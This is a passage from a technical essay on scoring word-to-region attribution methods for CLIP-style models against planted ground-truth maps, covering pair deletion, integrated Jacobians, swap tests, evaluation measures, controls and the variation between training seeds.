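| Adds the words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Needs both words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Needs either word | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The credits follow the same pattern as for the two red patches in the section on masking. When the tower needs both words, the credits from pair deletion add up to 2, twice the score. Integrated Jacobians raise both words together from a zero baseline to full strength. The slope for "red" equals the current strength of "cube", which averages 0.5 along this path, so each word gets a credit of 0.5.

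When either word alone is enough, pair deletion gives both words 0. A comparison with the planted map would count these zeros as two missed links, but they correctly describe the effect of removing one word. Integrated Jacobians find both links in all three towers but can't distinguish the towers.

The first two columns of scores do identify the tower and require only two extra captions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* bases its labels on the same comparison. It calls a feature "standalone" if its effect is the same by itself and in context, "amplified" if the context strengthens it, and "redundant" if the context already supplies it. On fitted models, it correctly identified standalone and amplified features in 97 and 98 per cent of cases respectively, and redundant ones in 74 per cent. The main difficulty with redundant features was distinguishing them from features that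 the context had switched off.

Pair values alone aren't enough to make that last distinction. In one of the study's examples, a function outputs 1 if either of two features is high, and both are high. In another, the function outputs 1 only if both features are high, and only one is. The Shapley interaction is −0.25 in both cases.

Even complete knowledge of a model would not settle how to divide a joint effect. *XAI-Units* includes hand-set networks that compute logical formulas exactly. It provides correct attributions for simple AND and OR functions but none for arbitrary formulas, even though every weight in those networks is also known. For a planted map, the safest rule is to require that words in a joint effect get credit on the right patch, and to record the amount separately. Pair deletion still fails this rule on the either-word tower, where it gives zeros, so researchers need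 to know which kind of tower they have before they count those zeros as errors.

### When attention moves a concept

In a transformer, the link between "red" and the red patch can be correct at the input but wrong in a later layer. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2024) describes the output of each attention head as a weighted sum across image locations. Researchers can therefore split the output among those locations, but the vector at each one may already contain information from other locations.

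An extreme case makes a useful test. Suppose a picture has a red square in the centre and an empty patch in the corner:

1. In the first layer, the corner attends to the centre and copies the vector for "red" into its own position.
2. In the second layer, the vector for the whole image attends only to the corner.
3. The image tower outputs that vector, and the picture matches "red" with a score of 1.

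An attribution method that stops between the two layers assigns all the credit to the corner and none to the red square in the centre. Erasing the centre's hidden vector at that point would indeed leave the score unchanged. At the input, pair deletion assigns 1 to the centre and 0 to the corner, because the corner is already blank. Both tables describe the model correctly, but only the input table matches the planted map.

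Attention can also move information gradually. In a hypothetical tower with 16 patches, each layer leaves 70 per cent of a patch's information in place and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15. Half of the information is still at the original patch after two layers, 20 per cent after five, and 8 per cent after 11, barely above the 6 per cent that an even spread would leave. A hidden-layer map at that depth would be almost uniform, even if the tower had used only the red square.

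CLIP probably doesn't lose position to this extent, since Moeller and colleagues usually found the right box with hidden-layer maps. But they acknowledge that hidden vectors aren't strictly tied to the input at the same position. A box that covers many patches would hide small shifts, while planted objects that fill exactly one patch would reveal them.

Researchers could measure mixing in a trained model without an attribution method. They would run the model on two pictures that differ only in the colour of one object, then copy the hidden vector at one position from the second run into the first. If copying the vector at the object's own position changes the score as much as recolouring the object does, the colour information is still there, but if copying a different position has that effect, attention has moved it. Repeating this at each layer would show the latest layer where an attribution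 method can stop and still have its positions correspond to places in the picture.

### Testing what the model relies on

These examples give three reasons why a correct attribution might differ from the planted map: the model learned other links, it combines or scales them in a way the map leaves out, or its hidden positions have drifted. Setting the towers' weights by hand removes the first reason. Zhang and colleagues justify this approach by the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for many equally accurate models using different information. With fixed weights, there is only one model to explain. The correct attributions must still be derived from the final score, including any scaling. Zhang and colleagues' networks are convolutional and fully connected, and they leave self-attention to later work, so their tests don't cover the position mixing that matters for CLIP.

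Sampling concepts independently makes the planted links more useful to a trained model but doesn't guarantee that it learns all of them, and accuracy won't show whether it has. In the small dataset, a model that ignores circles in both pictures and captions could still match every test picture with the right caption by the process of elimination described in the previous section.

A better check is to change one object and one word. Starting with a picture of a red square and a blue circle, researchers could repaint the square green and separately replace "red" with "green" in the caption. Comparing both pictures with both captions gives four scores. The swap score is the sum of the scores for the two matching combinations minus the sum for the other two. It has the same form as the pair-deletion score, but uses only pictures and captions of a kind the model saw in training.

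For a wrong pair, the square would again turn green while "blue" changed to "yellow". (The two new colours must differ, or they would match each other.) Here is what the concept-counting solution would score, with cosine scaling:

| Test | Square with "red" | Square with "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the patch and the word | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Swapping the colour and the word | 0.5 | 0 |

The swap gives exactly 0 for the wrong pair because it doesn't change the number of objects or words, so the embeddings stay the same length. A clearly negative swap score would be better evidence of a learned penalty than a negative pair-deletion score. Swaps can also show whether the model treats colour and shape as a unit. If researchers change the square's colour in the picture and the word "square" in the caption, a model that counts concepts scores 0. A model with a separate coordinate for each coloured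 shape scores half of what it scores when the changes match.

Changing only the caption, as Moeller and colleagues did, is a weaker test because a fall in the score shows that the word matters, but not which region it matched. In real photographs, editing the object as well could leave traces that affect the score, but in synthetic pictures the program can simply draw a different shape.

Swaps can also mislead, as they do for the model that ignores circles. If a triangle replaces the circle and the caption stays the same, the model detects the triangle and the score falls (from 1 to 0.71, counting shapes only), as if the model had relied on the circle. Deleting the circle instead leaves the score at 1, which reveals that the model ignores it. Researchers therefore need both tests. Including one-object pictures and their captions in the training data makes the deletion test fair. It also keeps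 the model from ignoring circles, since the model must then distinguish "square" from "square, circle".

Another approach is to change the model instead of its input. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* removed attention heads associated with a misleading cue from CLIP and tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds can mislead a classifier. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 48 to 73 per cent, which is good evidence that those heads had been harming the predictions. The same procedure could show how much a model depends on a shortcut planted in synthetic data. But accuracy over a group of pictures can't establish what the model used in any one of them.

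Researchers should run these checks on several models trained from different random starts. If the swap scores match the planted map in only some models, the data don't determine the links, and the map is a fair standard only for those models. Researchers should use the swap scores to decide whether to rely on the map, but not to replace it as the answer key. The scores come from the same kind of four-score difference as pair deletion, so using them as the key would favor that method.

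## How should an attribution be scored against the planted map?

Once the swap and deletion checks show that a model uses the planted links, the planted map can serve as ground truth. We still need a measure of how well an attribution agrees with it, and a method can score well on several common measures without matching any word to any region.

A scene with four patches and three words shows how this happens (its numbers are our own). Word 1 refers to an object that fills patches 1 and 2, and word 2 refers to an object in patch 3. Word 3 refers to nothing in the picture, and patch 4 is background. Two invented methods, X and Y, give these credits:

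| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted map, word 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted map, word 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Planted map, word 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method X, every word | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Method Y, word 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Method Y, word 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Method Y, word 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

X repeats one image map for every word, so it doesn't pair particular words with particular regions. Y gets the pairing mostly right but gives patch 2 very little credit.

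### What each measure rewards

Five measures apply to words that refer to something:

- **Top patch** is the share of words whose highest-credit patch is one that they refer to, as in the pointing game.
- **Credit share** is the part of a word's positive credit that falls on its own patches. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple objects, calls this relevance mass accuracy.
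- **Average precision** goes down the patches from most credit to least. At each correct patch it takes the share of patches so far that are correct, and then it averages those shares.
- **Sign agreement** is the share of planted links whose credit has the right sign.
- **Correlation** is the linear correlation between the method's cells and the known values.

These are the results for words 1 and 2, next to what random credit would score on average:

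| | X | Y | Random credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top patch | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Credit share | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Average precision | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Sign agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0 |

Y gets full marks on top patch because that metric requires only one correct patch per word. Credit share also misses the low credit on patch 2, since moving its 0.05 to patch 1 would leave the share unchanged. Average precision reflects it because the wrong patch 3 ranks above patch 2 for word 1. But average precision ignores the size of the credits, and its chance level is high on a short list of patches. X's 0.67 is only slightly above the 0.60 expected from a random order.

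Sign agreement can't distinguish the two methods here because every planted link is positive. It becomes useful when the map also has negative links, such as the −0.5 between "red" and blue patches in the hand-set towers.

Correlation is the only one of the five measures that uses the value of every cell. It suits hand-set towers, whose exact table is known. For a trained model, the map records only which links exist, so a faithful attribution would score lower if the model relies more on patch 1 than on patch 2. Correlation also stays the same if a method halves every credit, so the error in size has to be reported separately.

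Rank correlation is a poor substitute on sparse maps. The small dataset's maps have 80 cells, four of which are links. If a method ranks those four first but gives the other 76 cells slightly different values near zero, its rank correlation with the map is only 0.38, because those 76 cells are tied in the map.

### The word that refers to nothing

Top patch and average precision are undefined for word 3, which has no correct patch. A benchmark that leaves such words out does not penalize a method for falsely linking them to patches. X gives word 3 as much positive credit as the other words, while Y gives it none.

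A simple measure of false links is the positive credit on an unlinked word divided by the average positive credit on a linked one. X scores 1 and Y scores 0. Another option is a single credit share for the whole table. Adding word 3 then lowers X's share from 0.50 to 0.33 and leaves Y's at 0.82. The correlations also diverge, to 0.29 for X and 0.77 for Y.

Y's negative credit on word 3 needs a separate figure. It could be a correct mismatch penalty if the word names an absent object, but if the word is filler, Y's total of −0.3 is a substantial error. Researchers should calculate both figures before rescaling the credits. If they first scale each word's credits to add up to one, a filler word with a credit of 0.001 looks as strongly linked as "red".

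Other benchmarks with planted answers report something similar. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* gives the largest value that a method assigns to a pair with no interaction. On random forests, this was 5 per cent of the output's standard deviation for pair deletion and 3.3 per cent for the Shapley interaction. The largest false value tends to grow with the number of cells, so it is comparable only between tables of the same size. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which plants shortcuts in classifiers of image-text pairs, also tests inputs that contain no shortcut. At its chosen threshold, its method flagged every image shortcut tested and raised no false alarms. The absence of false alarms matters because a method that flagged everything would also catch every shortcut.

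### Removing what all the words share

To isolate pairing, take each patch's average credit over all the words and subtract it from that patch's cells. Do the same to the planted map, then correlate the two tables. Nothing remains of X, because every word had the same map, and its score is 0. Y's patch averages are 0.17, −0.02, 0.22 and 0, which leaves:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
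|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Word 2 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Word 3 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.32 | 0 |

After the same subtraction is applied to the planted map, the correlation with it is 0.83. A patch's average over the words is its row sum divided by the number of words, so subtracting that average removes the row-sum information, which is at best all that a first-order map of the whole caption contains.

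An attribution that gives every word the same map can still score above 0 if some words get more credit overall. If X doubled all its credits for word 1, it would still have one pattern for every word, but after the subtraction it would correlate with the planted map at 0.67, because word 1 happens to refer to the two brightest patches. The remedy is to keep only the linked words and scale each one's credits to the same total before subtracting, in both tables. The doubled version of X then scores 0 again, and Y scores 0.91.

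The test also needs captions that name at least two objects. If every word refers to the same patch, the subtraction removes the correct answer along with the shared map. The credit share of the subtracted table is not comparable with that of the original table. Y's share rises from 0.82 to 0.98 because the subtraction makes some wrong credits negative, and credit share excludes negative credits.

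### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

A measure can be tested by damaging a good explanation and checking whether its score gets worse. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested six measures this way for models of tabular data. Infidelity, which compares an explanation's predictions with the model's response to altered inputs, did not give a shuffled explanation a worse score. Complexity and sparseness, which favour explanations that concentrate credit on few features, gave the damaged explanation a better score than the intact one.

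The natural way to damage an attribution here is to swap the credits for words 1 and 2. Y's credit share then falls from 0.82 to 0.18, as it should, while X's stays at 0.50. A patch-deletion test that keeps the caption whole would not detect the swap, just as it does not detect the difference between Models A and B.

Even measures that pass such a test can rank different methods first. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* compared three interaction methods on random forests fitted to data with known interactions. TreeSHAP-IQ calculates Shapley interactions exactly for tree models.

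| | Real pairs among top-ranked | Correlation with the true interaction | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair deletion | 0.891 | 0.954 | 0.998 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.978 |

The Shapley interaction is best at finding the pairs but worst at getting the sign right, while TreeSHAP-IQ is best at estimating the size of the interactions. The best method therefore depends on the metric, though the differences are small and the correlation and sign columns cover only the functions with an exact formula for the interaction. The same benchmark also shows why each example should be scored before averaging. When the pair values were averaged over examples first, all three methods ranked the real pairs perfectly, so that ranking could not distinguish them.

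Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, found a similar reversal with first-order attributions of small tabular networks. On a linear task with five useful features and 15 irrelevant ones, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, found slightly more of the top features (0.915) than Katakam's own method, a filtered form of gradient times input (0.895). But LIME put 17 per cent of its credit on irrelevant features, compared with 7 per cent for Katakam's method. Only the difference in credit on irrelevant features is convincing, because the difference in top features found is smaller than the variation between runs.

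Katakam's rank correlations also need to be compared with the score a perfect ordering would get. The best score on the linear task was 0.71, and by our calculation a perfect ordering would get only about 0.76, because the 15 irrelevant features are tied in the answer key but not in the attribution.

The reversal can be much larger when a measure resembles the way a method works. In the main comparison of seven methods in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021), breakDown had the lowest correlation with the true Shapley values (−0.13) and the best monotonicity score (0.56). Monotonicity checks whether features, added in order of importance, have effects in a consistent order. Liu and colleagues point out that breakDown chooses features greedily by their effect on the output, which suits that measure.

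When scoring an attribution against a planted map, researchers should choose the main measure in advance, based on how well it tests which word matched which region. The correlation after subtraction tests this most directly. Average precision and the false-link figure cover what the correlation leaves out, and the other measures help explain a surprising result.

### Controls

Scoring random attributions gives a baseline for each measure. In the same comparison, Liu and colleagues' random weights scored 0.525 for monotonicity, while the real methods ranged from 0.517 to 0.562, so most of the methods are hard to tell from random weights on that measure. On correlation with true Shapley values, the random weights scored close to zero and the best method reached 0.93.

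In pictures with plain backgrounds, the random control should put credit only on the objects. A blank patch is identical to the grey baseline, so integrated Jacobians, pair deletion and FIxLIP all give it exactly zero at the input, whatever the model has learned. With two objects on 16 patches, a random map over all the patches finds the right patch in 6 per cent of cases. A map that credits only the two objects, with random and independent signs, finds it in 37.5 per cent, so a method could score six times the naive chance level on a model that has learned nothing.

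One control is to score the attributions of an untrained model, which has the same architecture as the trained one but keeps its starting weights, so it has learned no links between words and regions. A second control is to train a model after shuffling the captions among the pictures, which removes the links from the data but keeps the same pictures, words and training procedure. Katakam credits this pair of checks, on randomised models and randomised data, to Adebayo and colleagues (2018). A small model may memorise some of its shuffled pairs, so researchers should score it on new pictures. Good scores on either model would mean the result depends on something other than learned links.

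Two first-order controls are harder to beat than random credit. One repeats the whole-caption map for every word, as X does. If that map highlights both objects equally in a 16-patch picture, it scores 0.50 on top patch and credit share and 0.75 on average precision. Random credit over all the patches scores 0.06, 0.06 and 0.21. A method that beats random credit therefore shows that it finds objects, and if it also beats the repeated map, it shows that it matches some words to the right objects.

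The other first-order control is the table built from one-word queries. If a pairwise method does no better than this control on a dataset, the results on that dataset are no reason to prefer the pairwise method, and phrases or swapped pairings would make a harder test. The control needs signed maps, and the training data should include some one-word captions so that the queries are familiar inputs.

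The comparison should also give each method similar computing time. For 16 patches and five tokens, pair deletion takes 23 encodings, integrated Jacobians with 50 steps take 100 plus the backward passes, and FIxLIP over all possible masks takes 65,568.

Researchers can score each method at several time budgets, and once more with as much computation as it can use. The limited budgets show which method is practical, and the unlimited run shows whether a method's errors come from sampling or from the way it defines credit. Researchers should choose settings such as the layer, the baseline and FIxLIP's p using a separate set of scenes, because tuning on the test maps would give a method access to the answers it is scored against.

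### Training seeds and separate results

A planted-map score can vary because the pictures differ, because the attribution method may use random samples, and because another training run may produce a model with different links. Testing more pictures reduces only the uncertainty from differences between pictures.

Suppose a method's score has a standard deviation of 0.20 between pictures and 0.10 between trained models (invented figures). With 500 pictures and one model, the usual standard error is 0.009, but this leaves out the variation between models, and the score on another model could easily differ by 0.10. With ten models and 500 pictures each, the standard error of the average is about 0.03, nearly all of it from differences between models.

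Published error ranges often don't show how much a score would vary with a newly trained model. Baniecki and colleagues' recognition score of .92 ± .05 for integrated Jacobians gives the spread over 500 grids for one CLIP model. *Which Modality Decides?* averages three runs of the explanation. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* repeated its explanations ten times on one random forest with new background samples. Pair rankings agreed better between repeats for pair deletion (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) than for the Shapley interaction (0.77). Katakam comes closer to measuring variation between trained models, using four seeds that each generate new data, a new model and new attributions.

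Researchers should compare methods on the same models, because a model that is hard to explain may lower every method's score. They can report the difference between two methods' scores on each model. If the methods were equally good, one would still win on all five models about 6 per cent of the time. With six models this falls to 3 per cent, and with ten to 0.2 per cent. Ten runs are practical for a model with 250,000 weights.

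Pairing the scores by seed would help to interpret a result from Huang and colleagues. On unaltered captions, FIxLIP's average overlap score was 0.3 points above Grad-ECLIP's, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.4 points over five seeds. The averages are effectively tied, but FIxLIP could still have scored slightly higher on every seed.

Some models will fail the reliance checks. *Which Modality Decides?* keeps only the shortcut cases in which the classifier verifiably followed the shortcut, and Katakam scores only correctly classified examples. Both filters make the planted map a fairer standard, but they can also leave an unusually easy set of examples. A report should therefore include the number of models and scenes excluded, and the scores with and without them. Exclusions must not depend on the attribution scores.

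Each variation of the data needs its own row of results: plain and cluttered backgrounds, swapped pairings, repeated objects, unlinked words and each level of co-occurrence. An average over them depends on how many scenes of each kind the researchers made, and it can hide that a method does well on one kind and badly on another. In Katakam's tests, LIME had the second-best rank correlation of five methods on the linear task (0.70) and the worst on the two nonlinear ones (0.36 and 0.23). Liu and colleagues found that LIME's faithfulness score fell by as much as 90 per cent when the features were almost perfectly correlated, which is a reason to report each level of co-occurrence separately.

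Object size also affects the score. In the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, layer-wise relevance propagation placed 72 per cent of its top-ranked pixels correctly, compared with 53 per cent for integrated gradients. For regions of more than 1,000 pixels, the figures were 73 and 65 per cent, so most of the gap came from small objects.

The number of objects a caption names can change which of two pairwise methods scores higher. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, FIxLIP scored lower than integrated Jacobians on CLIP with 16-pixel patches when the caption named four objects, but it scored higher, .76 to .71, when the caption named only one.
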